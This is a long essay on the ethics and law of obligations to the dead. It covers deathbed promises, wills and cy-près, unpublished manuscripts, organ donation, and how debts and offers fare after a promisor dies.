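Rule utilitarians apply the test of consequences to rules, and then judge actions by the rules. Partridge's point that people need to rely on their survivors supports a rule of keeping deathbed promises. A rule utilitarian can therefore give the money to the jockey club while admitting that the hospital would do more good with it.

Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep a promise just because keeping promises is usually best. He compares this to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have. He also compares it to navigating by an almanac that gives the right position 99 per cent of the time. A navigator who has worked out his position directly and is sure of his calculation would be foolish to follow the almanac when the two disagree.

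According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lyons argued that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism because, whenever breaking a rule would do more good, one can improve the rule by adding an exception. The rule about promises to the dying might become "keep your promise, unless it is secret and somebody else could make better use of the money". With enough exceptions, following the rules would mean doing exactly what Smart recommends.

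A rule utilitarian can answer that this exception would do harm once people knew about it. Anyone dying with a single person at the bedside would realise that this person could break the promise if they thought of a better use for the money. D. H. Hodgson argued similarly about act utilitarianism as a whole, saying that promising could not survive in a society of known act utilitarians because nobody would have reason to rely on a promise. Smart's friend would presumably have taken little comfort from the promise if he had expected Smart to act on his own theory.

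But nobody will learn about the exception from Smart's one secret breach. He thinks "suppose everyone did the same" is a good objection only if his action would lead others to do the same. Rule utilitarians think the consequences of everyone doing the same matter even if others won't do it. This disagreement, more than anything about death, explains why act and rule utilitarianism give different answers.

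#### How much more good is enough

In his Gifford Lectures, Ross defended the view that we recognise several moral principles, including keeping promises and doing good. Someone who accepts this view can give the money to the hospital if it would do far more good there, perhaps because the hospital would otherwise close, but not if it would do only slightly more. This fits ordinary judgments better than either utilitarian theory does, although it leaves open how much more good is enough.

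Ross appealed to what honest people would think. *How people perceive the minds of the dead* (Doyle and Gray, 2020) studied people's actual views about last wishes that nobody had promised to carry out. In one experiment, 112 people each read two stories about a man who wanted his traditional restaurant to stay traditional after he left it to his son. In both stories, the son modernised the menu to keep up with trends, but one father had died conscious and the other in a coma. Participants then rated six statements on a scale from 1 to 7, such as that the change was wrong or that it harmed the father.

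The average rating was 2.87 for the man who died conscious and 2.53 for the man who died in a coma. Both are below the midpoint of 4, so on the whole the participants did not condemn the son. They may have thought him more at fault than the averages suggest, because half the statements were about whether the father was a victim, was harmed or suffered. Even so, the father's wish seems to have counted for little by itself. The son had not given his word, so the result does not show what people would think of Smart or Zaina. It is also hard to see why being conscious at death should give someone a stronger claim, which is a reason not to rely heavily on judgments like these.

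### Whether time weakens a promise

Zaina has kept her promises for ten years, and many people would find a wedding now easier to accept than one a month after the funeral. But a wedding that early might suggest that she had not cared much about Yvonne, which would hurt Yvonne's family even if Zaina had promised nothing. So the fact that people would accept a later wedding more easily doesn't show that the promise has weakened, just as a debt doesn't shrink merely because ten years have passed.

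Time matters mainly because circumstances change. Hanson argues that the wishes of the dead count because they are choices, and that anyone who values their own choices must value other people's, whatever they think about the moral status of the dead. For the same reason, a choice can stop binding us if respecting it would damage other people's ability to choose too much. In his example, Alberto borrows Foteini's car and agrees to return it by five o'clock, but on the way back he meets someone who urgently needs medical help. He may return the car late without disrespecting Foteini.

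Hanson treats the dead the same way. Someone makes a reasonable request to be buried in the family mausoleum in a city centre, but then dies during an epidemic after showing signs of the virus. The executors may refuse the request without wronging that person, even if very little time has passed since it was made.

Hanson still gives some weight to Tutankhamun's probable wish that nobody disturb his body, more than three thousand years after his death. He thinks archaeologists could justify examining it because tomb robbers might otherwise have destroyed it and they had no other way to learn from it. Now that scanners let archaeologists study mummies without unwrapping them, he considers unwrapping almost always disrespectful. So a dead person's wish can become more binding over time if it becomes easier to respect.

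Hanson's view seems right about time, but his standard may be too easy to meet, since almost anything useful to the living gives them more knowledge or more options. If that were enough, the living could ignore the wishes of the dead whenever they were inconvenient. It is better to combine his point about circumstances with Ross's view that breaking a promise must do much more good than keeping it.

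Time also makes it harder to know what a promisee would have agreed to. Zaina was married to Yvonne, so she can make an informed guess. In a hundred years, the people running the trust will probably have little to go on except its written terms.

### What Zaina may do

Zaina's promise to Yvonne to give up coffee is trivial, but if doing so is easy for Zaina, she also has little reason to break the promise. Philosophers disagree about what makes a promise weighty. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it depends on how much harm breaking the promise would do, and Michael Gill thinks it depends on how much the promisee values having the promise kept. The coffee promise has almost no weight on Sinnott-Armstrong's view, but it may have more on Gill's, since Yvonne cared enough to repeat the request on her deathbed.

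Yvonne's mistake is a better reason for Zaina to think she is free of the promise. Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that a promise turns an existing reason to do something for the promisee's sake into a duty. Yvonne seems to have wanted to protect Zaina from illness. If coffee isn't dangerous, avoiding it doesn't protect Zaina, and it is hard to think of another reason to avoid it for Yvonne's sake. Nobody has proved that coffee is safe in every respect, but Yvonne had no real evidence against it, and she would probably have dropped the request if she had understood that.

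Liberman would probably say that Zaina still has some obligation. Liberman imagines a passenger on a delayed plane who promises a stranger to write a bad review of the airline. The review would achieve nothing and the stranger will never look for it, but Liberman thinks the passenger has at least a weak obligation to write it. Quite a small reason should outweigh an obligation this weak, and enjoying coffee may be enough. Pressure at the bedside hardly matters, because Zaina might well have made the same promise over breakfast.

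The promise about the trust is the closest to Smart's, because the money could do more good elsewhere. But Yvonne's wish would have carried some weight even without a promise. For wishes that nobody has promised to carry out, Brink suggests asking whether the dead person would have had full control over the matter while alive, and whether the wish harms anyone. Yvonne could spend her money as she liked, but she had no such control over what Zaina drank. Pressure also matters little here, because Yvonne could have left the money to the same cause in her will if Zaina had refused.

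Yvonne's mistake also matters less for the trust than it does for coffee. People fund research partly because they don't yet know the answer, so the lack of conclusive evidence about caffeine doesn't make the trust pointless. It would be pointless if further research were very unlikely to find anything. Zaina would need to ask somebody who knows the field rather than rely on her impression that the money is being wasted.

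If she turns out to be right, the loss to people who could have benefited from the money is a strong reason to change the trust. Zaina has already set it up, so she must decide whether to ask a court to change its terms, which courts sometimes allow. That would go against Yvonne's request that the money serve only one purpose forever. Zaina should therefore ask for the smallest change that would stop the waste, just as archaeologists should scan a mummy instead of unwrapping it when a scan is enough. Paying for research into the illness that killed Yvonne would preserve much more of what she wanted than giving the money to a jockey club, or even to a hospital.

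**Marriage.** Zaina can't appeal to a mistake, because Yvonne's wish did not depend on a false belief. Nothing unforeseen has happened either, since Yvonne expected Zaina to have other relationships and still asked her not to remarry. A promise never to remarry matters only if the person who made it later wants to marry, so that desire can hardly be what ends the promise. Yvonne would probably not have released Zaina from it.

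Pressure at the bedside matters most for this promise. A dying wife is very hard to refuse, and Zaina had little chance to imagine how she might want to live ten years later. This pressure more plausibly weakens the promise than voids it. Coerced promises don't bind, but Yvonne made no threat, and if the sadness of the occasion counted as coercion, hardly any deathbed promise would be valid. Zaina also couldn't revise the promise with Yvonne as her life changed, as living couples can.

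Zaina has to weigh the promise against the rest of her own life and the wishes of a partner who promised Yvonne nothing. Because Yvonne accepted that Zaina might have other relationships, keeping the promise would deprive the couple only of what marriage would add. That is very little for some couples, but the legal security and public commitment matter a great deal to others. Zaina should be suspicious of her own estimate, as Smart's unhappy husband should be of his, but she doesn't have to ignore it.

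If marriage really matters to Zaina and her partner, she may accept the proposal. People who think the dead cannot be wronged will readily agree, while those who disagree should admit that Yvonne would have a stronger complaint about the wedding than about the coffee or the trust. Zaina would be breaking her promise, and she would still have a reason to make amends. She can't apologise to Yvonne, but she can tell her partner and Yvonne's family what she promised, and she can avoid telling them that Yvonne would have been happy about the marriage.

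## Wishes left in wills

Suppose Zed had left his car to a cousin in his will. That wish would bind somebody even if Zed had never mentioned it to anyone, because a testator (the person who makes a will) doesn't need anyone to agree to the instructions beforehand.

Wills also differ from promises in who can cancel them. Zaina needed Yvonne to release her, but testators can cancel their own wills whenever they like, even if the people named in them are counting on the money. A will therefore binds nobody until the testator, the only person who could change it, has died.

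### From a signature to a transfer

The will must first be valid, which in England and Wales still depends on the *Wills Act 1837*. It must be in writing, and the testator must sign it or have someone else sign it in their presence and at their direction. Two witnesses must be present together when the testator signs or acknowledges the signature, and each must also sign. For wills made between 31 January 2020 and 31 January 2024, witnesses could attend by video. The rules are strict because nobody can ask the testator after their death whether they meant a page of notes to be their will or only a draft.

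Strict rules can also defeat a wish that everybody knows is genuine. In May 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed replacing the 1837 Act. One proposal, as described in the UK Government's first response, would let judges uphold a will whose intentions are clear even if the testator missed some formalities. Courts in some other places can already do this, according to National Law Review's *Electronic Wills Around the World* (2026). The government was due to reply in full by May 2026, but Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026) noted in mid-November that it still hadn't. A week later, Rose's *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (2026) reported the strongest sign yet that the government plans to modernise wills.

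A will usually names an executor to carry it out, who can refuse. An executor who takes the job proves the will to a court, collects the property, pays the debts and transfers what remains to the people named. If the will sets up a trust, the executor hands the money to trustees, who manage it for as long as the trust lasts.

If Zed's executor keeps the car, the cousin can sue. For charitable gifts, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867) that the attorney general enforces them because the people who might benefit are too indefinite a group to sue for themselves. Relatives may also go to court, though often to overturn a will, since they may inherit if it fails. All these people assert their own claims or the public's. The testator's wish decides who gets the property, but the law treats the resulting obligations as owed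 to the living.

Some instructions in a valid will bind nobody. If Zed asked for cremation in his English will, his executor could still lawfully bury him, because a person's body is not property that can be left in a will. Other requests are worded too loosely to bind anyone, as was Peter's expression of confidence in Chinh.

### Why a dead owner's choices should count

American law gives owners very wide freedom to decide who gets their property when they die. Yet *Freedom of Testamentary Disposition* (2023) finds all the leading defences of this freedom lacking, including arguments from property, autonomy and social utility. Such arguments can be tested on a wish that benefits nobody living, such as the one in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust*, a Missouri case of 1975. A woman had instructed her executor in her will to demolish her house in St Louis. Neighbours sued, and an appeal court stopped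 the demolition.

#### Ownership

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that people who may give their property away may also choose when the gift takes effect, so a bequest is just "a postponed gift". Kendrick (2011), in *The Lockean Rights of Bequest and Inheritance*, finds a similar basis in John Locke, who derived the right of bequest from owners' power to dispose of their goods but did not think it absolute. Cogger (2020) similarly describes the right to leave property in South African law as a natural extension of what owners can do while alive.

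A bequest differs from an ordinary gift in more than its date. If Zed gave his cousin his car now, he would have to do without it, but if he leaves it to his cousin in his will, he keeps it for life and can change his mind until he dies. He therefore gives nothing away while he is alive, and by the time his cousin has a right to the car, he no longer exists. *The power to bequeath* argues that the classic accounts of private ownership fail to justify bequest.

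Even if ownership includes a power to give at death, it may not include a power to destroy. The woman in St Louis could have demolished her house while she was alive, but Spencer's argument doesn't extend to her will, since demolition transfers nothing to anyone. A living owner who destroys a house bears the loss, which is a good reason to leave such decisions to owners, but once the owner is dead, the heirs and the neighbours bear it.

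#### The plans of the living

Another defence of wills appeals to their effects on the living. Mondaq's *Testamentary Freedom v Family Obligation* quotes Jeremy Bentham, who thought that a man who could make a will could reward "dutiful and meritorious conduct" in his family. Parents may also save more if they can choose who inherits the money. This is close to Partridge's argument that the living need to be able to rely on their survivors.

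These benefits arise before the death, so they are easy to overlook afterwards. A judge can see how rewriting a harsh will would help the family, but can't see the other people who may save less, or give their property away too early, once they learn that courts rewrite wills. *Restricting Testamentary Freedom* (2013) makes this objection to courts that disregard donors' intentions to do the best they can for the heirs. *Is the Freedom to Bequeath a Basic Liberty?* (2022) also bases its case on the interests of the living, but argues that John Rawls's theory of justice should count bequest among the basic liberties, which would protect it even when it doesn't make people save more.

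In *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, Dees (2019) doubts that such arguments can stand alone. If the dead have no interests, he says, we should teach people to stop projecting themselves into the future, not build institutions that support the illusion. This seems unfair to a mother who saves for her child. She is under no illusion, because she wants the child to be provided for, and the will achieves that.

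Dees's objection is much stronger in the case of the house, where demolition would benefit nobody living. Expecting it may have made the owner happier, but few people would save less if they knew that courts refuse to allow it. At most, the argument from planning supports a general practice of carrying out wills, with exceptions that people can find out about in advance.

#### The interests of the dead

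*The power to bequeath* concludes that any plausible justification for bequests must explain what interests they serve after the owner's death. Whether such interests exist is the same question that divides people over posthumous harm. Dees compares a life to a sculpture. In 1972 a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer. Dees thinks the attack damaged one of Michelangelo's life projects as well as the statue, and did so in 1972, four centuries after his death. On this view, ignoring a dead person's most important wishes can similarly damage the life they made, even though they no longer feel anything.

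This is the only one of the three defences that directly supports carrying out a wish that benefits nobody living. Its support may not be very strong, because Dees holds that the interests of the dead can fade and that those of the living can outweigh them. A defender would also have to explain why an empty plot in St Louis was among its owner's important projects.

The idea that wills are enforced to protect what mattered most to the dead also fits the law rather badly. The Blog of the APA's *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead* (2017) points out that the state does not enforce a deathbed promise not to remarry. Yvonne, to whom Zaina made such a promise, probably cared far more about it than most testators care about who gets the car. On that view, it would be odd to enforce the gift of a car and ignore the promise. The difference makes more sense if the law is meant to help living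 people plan what happens to their property, without letting them control one another's lives.

### What a will cannot do

Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines a country where citizens can write a "perpetual vote" into their wills, and the government counts it in every election forever. He thinks we should reject this system, partly because the dead neither gain nor suffer from what a government does, and partly because they can't learn anything new. The same two worries apply when people use wills to decide what happens to their property.

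Many legal systems reserve part of an estate for close relatives, a rule called forced heirship. In France, one child is entitled to half, two children share two thirds, and three or more share three quarters. England has no fixed shares, but under a 1975 Act a spouse, a child or certain dependants can ask a court for reasonable provision. Both approaches exist because people have duties to their families while alive and shouldn't be able to escape them by dying. Bentham's argument about reward counts against fixed shares, since a child who is certain to inherit has less to gain from being dutiful.

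In England and Wales, marriage normally revokes any earlier will, so if Zaina married there, she would usually have to make a new one. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records an MP's complaint that this lets people marry someone vulnerable in order to inherit. The Law Commission wants to abolish the rule, but in June 2026 the minister promised only to consider the proposal carefully.

**Harm and waste.** Testators sometimes attach conditions to a gift, such as that a son marry within his religion. Swennen and Barbaix (2014), in *Ethical Wills*, argue that in Belgian, Dutch, French and German law, public policy and human rights extensively restrict conditions on beneficiaries' religious or family choices. Dees discusses William Marsh Rice, who wanted to found a free institute in Houston for white residents of the city and state. The trustees of what became Rice University later dropped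 the racial restriction because it was intolerable, and the promise of free tuition because they could no longer afford it. Dees thinks they were right, because Rice's broader aim was a first-class university. That explains the change to tuition well, but the racial restriction would have been indefensible even if it had been Rice's main aim.

The rule against perpetuities stops people from tying up property for generations they will never know. In its traditional form, the rule voids a gift unless it is certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when the testator died. Lawyers call that person a "life in being". Roughly, the rule lets testators provide for the children they know, and for grandchildren until they grow up.

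Francis Jackson of Boston, whose will was at issue in the Massachusetts case, died in 1861. He left a third of the residue of his estate in trust, with the income going to his son James for life. After James died, half the income was to go to his children for their lives, and when the last of them died, the whole fund was to go to a board of trustees who campaigned against slavery.

James had no living children when the case began. Suppose he had a daughter in 1865 and died in 1880. James was alive in 1861 and so counts as a life in being, but his daughter does not. The deadline is therefore 1901, 21 years after his death. If the daughter lived to 75, the board would get the fund in 1940, 39 years too late. Under the traditional rule, the gift that follows her death is void from the start because it might come too late, however long she lives.

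Jackson also provided that if James left no children, the fund would go to the board when James died. James was a life in being, so the gift would take effect in time. The court accepted this distinction, holding that such a gift is not too remote if the son or daughter in fact leaves no surviving children.

The traditional period no longer applies everywhere. Most new trusts in England and Wales have a fixed limit of 125 years under the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, and some American states have abolished the limit. Charitable trusts can generally last forever, because the public has an interest in them. Yvonne could therefore ask for permanent research into caffeine, but under the traditional rule she could not set up a permanent private fund for her relatives.

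### Money left to end slavery

A charitable trust that lasts forever may outlive its purpose. A court can then redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Jackson's will is a famous example.

He left $10,000 to the anti-slavery board, whose members included the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to spend on books, newspapers, speeches and whatever else would turn public opinion against slavery. He left the board another $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery. Some of his relatives disputed the gifts. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States.

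The heirs argued that Jackson had wanted to free the slaves, not to educate or feed them. Now that the slaves were free, they said, his wish had been met and the money should go to the family. The court disagreed, because the gifts were lawful when Jackson died and had belonged to charity from that moment. He had also hoped that the board would become permanent, and his gift to people escaping slavery showed that he wanted to help them as well as to change the law. Freed people still badly needed help and education.

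The judges relied on English precedents. A hospital founded for forty lepers had become a general infirmary once leprosy was nearly extinct, though lepers were still given preference. Lady Mico had left £1,000 in 1670 "to redeem poor slaves", and the fund had since grown a hundredfold. After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, a court used the money to educate the freed people.

A court officer then considered how to spend Jackson's money. Four of the seven trustees who had accepted the role wanted to spend part of the money on the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper. He rejected the proposal because the paper sold no more than 3,000 copies and the cause it was founded for had succeeded. The court sent what remained of the larger gift to an association that ran schools for freed people in the South. The $1,049.90 left of the smaller gift went to poor people of African descent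 in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

Jackson had also provided money for his other great cause, securing laws that would give women the vote and equal civil rights. The court held that a gift to change the law is not charitable, so it could not apply cy-près. Jackson had paid the first $5,000 during his lifetime, but he had also meant the women's rights board to receive a third of the residue eventually.

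Two years later the trustees were back in court. Phillips and three others, including Jackson's brother Edmund, wanted no more than $5,000 to go to the schools and the rest to help Black Americans gain the vote. They believed Jackson would have preferred this. Chapman replied in *Attorney General v. Garrison* that the trustees had to follow the earlier order and that the court couldn't have approved a political purpose anyway. The court removed all four. Edmund wrote in a letter held by Digital Commonwealth that he didn't think the court had any right to decide what happened to the legacy.

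The four men may well have been right about Jackson. He had called the country "this infamous Union" in his will, and the friends he chose as trustees knew him better than the judges did. But voting rights were also their own cause, so they had the same reason to distrust their guess as Zaina has when she wonders whether Yvonne would have blessed her wedding. Under cy-près, judges look for evidence in the will instead of relying on friends, and they exclude purposes that the law does not recognise as charitable. The money can therefore go to a respectable use that the dead person would not have chosen.

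The court in 1867 also said it could not change a gift merely for policy or convenience if the trustees could still carry it out as written. By that standard, Yvonne's trust would have to keep paying for caffeine research, because that research is still possible. Modern rules are more flexible. In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 allows a change when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money, and the model trust code adopted by many American states allows one when the purpose has become wasteful. Zaina would have a reasonable case under either if the research is a waste of money.

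### Wishes that survivors can ignore

Franz Kafka left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished papers. After Kafka's death in 1924, Brod published them instead, starting with *The Trial*. Brod said he had told Kafka beforehand that he would refuse. If so, he broke no promise, and Kafka could have asked someone else.

Gabriel García Márquez worked for years on his last novel, *Until August*, while losing his memory to dementia. His younger son, Gonzalo, recalled that he "told me directly that the novel had to be destroyed" (Artdaily, *Gabriel García Márquez wanted to destroy his last novel*). He died in 2014, leaving 769 pages of drafts and notes in an archive at the University of Texas. Gonzalo and his brother read a version in 2022 and considered for "about three seconds" whether publishing it would be a betrayal (Smithsonian Magazine, *Gabriel García Márquez’s Sons Publish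 Novel the Author Wanted to Destroy*). They decided that it would, but published it anyway in March 2024. In their preface, they wrote that they had put "his readers' pleasure ahead of all other considerations" (Axios, *The "lost" novel of Gabriel García Márquez released*, 2024).

Rodrigo, the elder son, gave Kahn (2024) two further reasons: his father had lost the ability to judge which of his books deserved publication, and both parents had often told their sons they could do whatever they liked once the parents were dead. That permission would be close to a release granted in advance. But a later instruction about one book would normally override a general permission, unless the person giving the instruction was no longer competent to decide. The sons' case therefore depends on how much judgment their father still had when he told Gonzalo to destroy the novel. The sons, who wanted to publish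 it, assessed this themselves.

Nobody who could have gone to court had much reason to, because the heirs made the decision and no beneficiary lost anything by it. Unlike a gift, a wish to have something destroyed has no recipient who will insist that it be carried out.

Organ donors' wishes can go unfulfilled in the same way, even though carrying them out can save lives. In England, a decision recorded on the organ donor register counts as legal consent, but in practice doctors do not go ahead if the family refuses. In 2025/26, families across the UK overruled 167 people who had registered or otherwise expressed a decision to donate (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026), compared with 175 the year before (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Annual PDA report*, 2025).

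Families refuse donation much more often when the law presumes consent because the person recorded no decision. In 2025/26, they did not support donation in 602 of 1,092 such cases (55%). When they knew what their relative had wanted, almost 90% agreed. Some of the difference may arise because registered donors tend to come from families who already favour donation. Even so, it suggests that a clear wish considerably influences survivors who are free to ignore it.

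Dees, who wants to be a donor, thinks that if his family refused, they would harm both his life's projects and the patients who could have had his organs. The usual reasons for limiting the power of the dead do not apply here, since the donor's wish is neither wasteful nor harmful and controls nobody's life. Doctors presumably give way to families to avoid distressing them and losing public trust. The NHS Blood and Transplant working group that reported in January 2026 proposed supporting more families to agree. In 2025/26, 434 people in the UK died waiting for a transplant, but any of their relatives would find it very hard to show that a particular donor's kidney would have gone to their family member.

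## What a person's death does to the promises that person made

Yvonne's death left nobody who could release Zaina from her promise. If the promisor dies instead, the promisee is still alive, but the person who was supposed to act no longer can.

Suppose a portrait painter called Marian dies with three promises outstanding. She had promised to repay her neighbour Paul £5,000, agreed to paint a judge's portrait, and put up posters offering £500 to anyone who found her lost dog, which nobody had yet found. Only Paul can expect to get roughly what Marian promised him.

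### The loan

Paul would once have been in a much weaker position. English lawyers had a maxim, *actio personalis moritur cum persona*, meaning that a personal action (a lawsuit) dies with the person. The first case known to quote it, in 1496, concerned a woman who had died before paying the damages she owed for defamation. Barbour explains in *The History of Contract in Early English Equity* that in the medieval common law a creditor could sue a dead person's executors for a debt only if there was a deed. One reason was that a living debtor could answer a claim based on a spoken agreement by swearing that he owed nothing, but his executors could not swear this for him.

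*Sources of English Legal History* (Baker and Milsom, 1986) includes the record of a case in which a man's promise bound his estate after he died. In 1519, Robert Penson urged Oliver Cleymond to sell six barrels of salted salmon to Roger Penson for £6, and promised that he or his executors would pay if Roger did not pay within a year. Roger never paid, Robert died, and Cleymond sued Robert's widow and executrix, Tamsin. The judges decided for Cleymond because he had no other remedy at common law and had handed over the fish in reliance on Robert's word. They also thought it wrong to leave Robert's soul in danger if he had left enough money to pay.

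Chief Justice Fyneux explained why the maxim did not apply. If a man beats someone and then dies, the victim can no longer sue, because nobody can punish the attacker. But Cleymond wanted only the price of his salmon, and Robert's executors could give him exactly what Robert would have given him. When the maker of a promise has died, the right question seems to be whether someone else can give exactly what the maker would have given. This explains most of the difference between Paul and the judge.

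Other lawyers resisted. When Knightley argued in 1535 that a debt remains unchanged when the debtor dies, and that executors who hold the debtor's goods should therefore pay it, Anthony Fitzherbert, by then a judge, replied that the debt had died too. He told Knightley to put the salmon case out of his books, although he had been Cleymond's own counsel in it. The courts disagreed for decades. Baker and Milsom include a 1557 decision that held executors liable for wheat the dead man had agreed to sell, and a note that the chief justice of another court refused to allow such claims in 1571.

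Pinchon's Case established in 1611 that liability on a contract could pass to a dead debtor's estate. The court still held that "collateral" promises, such as a guarantee of somebody else's debt, ended when the promisor died. Robert's promise about the salmon looks like one of these. Sanders v Esterby removed the exception a few years later. The maxim still applied to wrongs such as assault until 1934, when Parliament abolished it for nearly everything except defamation.

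Paul can therefore claim his £5,000 from Marian's estate, but only up to the value of her assets. Baker and Milsom report an early discussion of this limit from 1587, when Margery Cottington sued Anne Hulett, the widow and executrix of a man who had borrowed £200. The chief justice pointed out that an executor could plead that she held none of the dead man's assets, or that she had already paid everything out properly. Even if she lost, the judgment would be against the dead man's goods. So if Marian leaves £3,000, Paul gets £3,000 at most, and her children do not have to pay the rest. If she leaves £12,000, the executor must pay Paul before giving anything to the beneficiaries of her will.

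The limit is fair to the children, who borrowed nothing. It is also fair to Paul, who took the risk that Marian would be unable to repay him when he lent her the money. An executor can still take on liability beyond the limit by making a new promise. Older American cases held that executors who had assets in hand and promised to pay a debt themselves became personally liable for it.

### The portrait

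Paul can be repaid with anyone's money, but the judge wanted a portrait by Marian. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts §262* covers the death of a person who is necessary for performance, and Ricks (2004) notes in *The Death of Offers* that such a death discharges the obligation. The estate therefore does not break the contract by failing to deliver a picture. The executor does not have to hire another painter, and the judge does not have to accept a substitute's work. If the judge paid a deposit, he can normally get it back, perhaps less what Marian had already spent.

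The result would be different if Marian had agreed to supply the judge with a dozen plain picture frames, because her executor could buy them from a shop. It would also be different if she had missed the deadline and cost him money before she died, because his claim for that loss would have arisen during her lifetime and her estate could pay it, just as it can pay Paul.

### The reward

Marian's poster is an offer, and it becomes a contract only when somebody accepts it by finding the dog. Under section 48 of the Restatement, nobody can accept an offer after the person who made it has died. In most American courts, this applies even if the finder hasn't heard about the death. So someone who finds the dog the day after Marian dies has no contract with anyone.

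The Restatement's own commentary criticises the rule as a relic of the "obsolete view" that a contract requires a meeting of minds. Ricks traces it to the French jurist Robert Pothier, who imagined a buyer posting an offer to a distant merchant and dying before it arrived. Pothier thought no contract could result, because the buyer's will to make one had ended. But contract law no longer requires both sides to intend what they appear to agree to. In a Virginia case, a man called Zehmer sat in a bar and wrote out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000, then later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. If a contract can bind someone who secretly never meant to make it, the fact that death ends a person's intentions does not seem a good enough reason to cancel their offer.

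An offer can survive the death of the person who made it if somebody has paid to keep it open, an exception Page states in *The Law Of Contracts*. The payment makes the offer irrevocable for an agreed time, so the estate must honour it. Ricks adds that most courts accept a token payment, even a single dollar.

The other possible exception is for somebody who has begun what the offer asked for. Under section 45 of the Restatement, a person who makes this kind of offer must then leave it open long enough for the other to finish. Suppose a man has caught Marian's dog and is driving it home when she dies. The contracts scholar Arthur Corbin thought an offer should survive the death in such a case, but he cited no decision that held so, and Ricks could not find one. Somebody who had only spent a weekend searching would have a weaker argument, because a court might regard the search as preparation.

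An offer can end when the person who made it dies, even if that person wanted it to survive. In February 1996, an elderly Minnesota woman named Helen Severtson signed an offer to sell her property to her neighbours, the Thorsons, for $100,000, payable to her estate if she was dead. They proposed paying her to keep the offer open, but she refused because she thought taking money would cheapen their friendship. She died in August, and they accepted in October. The trial judge held that the offer had survived because she had intended it to. The court of appeals reversed, though the Thorsons would probably have been entitled to buy the property if she had taken a dollar from them to keep the offer open.

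Ricks could think of no compelling reason for that result, although he defends the rule in ordinary cases. Someone who hears of a death is warned that circumstances have changed. The dead person can't withdraw the offer, and her executor may not know that it exists, so someone could otherwise wait to see whether the bargain became profitable and accept it only then. Neither reason depends on what happens to anybody's will. Ricks argues that people who spent money before they heard of the death should recover what they lost, under the Restatement's separate rule for promises that people have relied on. A searcher who had spent £60 on petrol would get £60 back, but not the £500. When he wrote, no court had used that rule in this way.

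### What the heirs owe

Marian left everything to her son Leo and nothing to her daughter Ruth. Once the executor has paid her debts, neither child has any further legal duty to the people she made promises to. Marian had promised her goddaughter £2,000 for a training course, but the goddaughter gave nothing in return, so she cannot enforce the promise. Leo and Ruth may still wonder whether they ought to pay her.

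It is hard to see how Leo could inherit Marian's duties along with her property. On the authority account of promising, Marian gave her goddaughter a say over what Marian did, but she could not give anyone a say over what Leo does. Leo did not assure the goddaughter of anything, invite her to make plans, or ask for her trust. Robert Penson said that his executors would pay for the salmon, but naming other people in a promise does not commit them to it. If duties passed down a family, Ruth would have them too, and the children of people who died bankrupt would owe their parents' debts.

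More plausibly, Leo owes the money as the price of what he receives. The creditor's lawyers in the wheat case of 1557 argued similarly that executors who had enough to pay everyone should not keep the remainder for themselves, and that leaving the seller's promise unkept would benefit only the executors. The legal scholar Herman Oliphant, whom Ricks quotes, also thought it obvious that people who receive a dead person's property for nothing should bear the loss from her death before someone who accepted her offer does.

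This explains why Leo's obligation would stop at the value of his inheritance and why Ruth has none. It also distinguishes Leo from someone who buys Marian's house at full price, because Leo gave nothing for his inheritance and could have turned it down. And because Leo now owns both the dog and the £500, it suggests that he should pay someone who found the dog without knowing Marian was dead, even though section 48 lets him refuse.

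But Leo's gain does not explain why he should pay the goddaughter rather than a needier student. For him to owe her in particular, she must already have had a claim on Marian's property that survived Marian's death. It is easy to believe that Paul had such a claim, since his own money is part of what Leo would otherwise inherit. It is also fairly easy to believe that the goddaughter had one if she has enrolled on the course and given up her job. If she had made no plans, she has lost only a present she was looking forward to, and Leo's obligation to her seems much weaker.

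Promises that are not about money are harder to weigh against an inheritance. Suppose Marian had promised Paul that she would never cut down the tree that shades his garden, and her son Leo has now inherited the house and the tree. That he received the house from her is some reason to think he should keep her promise about how to use it. Yet the promise has no end date, and if the roots began to damage the walls, keeping it could eventually cost him more than the house is worth. The inheritance could then no longer justify holding him to it. Unlike Zaina, though, Leo can ask Paul to release him.

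The weakest possibility is that Marian's children owe nothing but have a reason to honour her word. This fits Ruth best. If the estate repaid only £3,000 of the loan, she might give Paul the other £2,000 from her savings so that her mother would not have left a friend out of pocket. The judges in 1520 would have said that the gift was good for Marian's soul. Someone who believes in posthumous harm could say that Marian wanted to keep her word, and that it is bad for her if nobody keeps it. Ruth might also do it because she loved her mother. Whatever her reason, Paul would have no complaint against her if she kept the money.

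Her position is less comfortable if Marian borrowed the £5,000 to pay Ruth's school fees. Ruth then benefited more from the loan than Leo did, although she inherits nothing. But she was a child and could not have refused, and Paul chose to lend to her mother. She has good reason to be grateful to him, and perhaps to help him if he needs the money, but she still does not owe him the debt.

### Pledges to give away half a fortune

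In 2010, Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people publicly promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, either during their lives or at death. The pledge is voluntary, and its administrators do not track who has kept it.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 American signatories who had died, treating each couple as one. Eight had given away at least half their wealth, and the average for all 22 was 43%. Chuck Feeney gave away his entire $8 billion before he died. The report comes from the Institute for Policy Studies, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes as a progressive think tank. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) still relied on the report for its account of how signatories had done.

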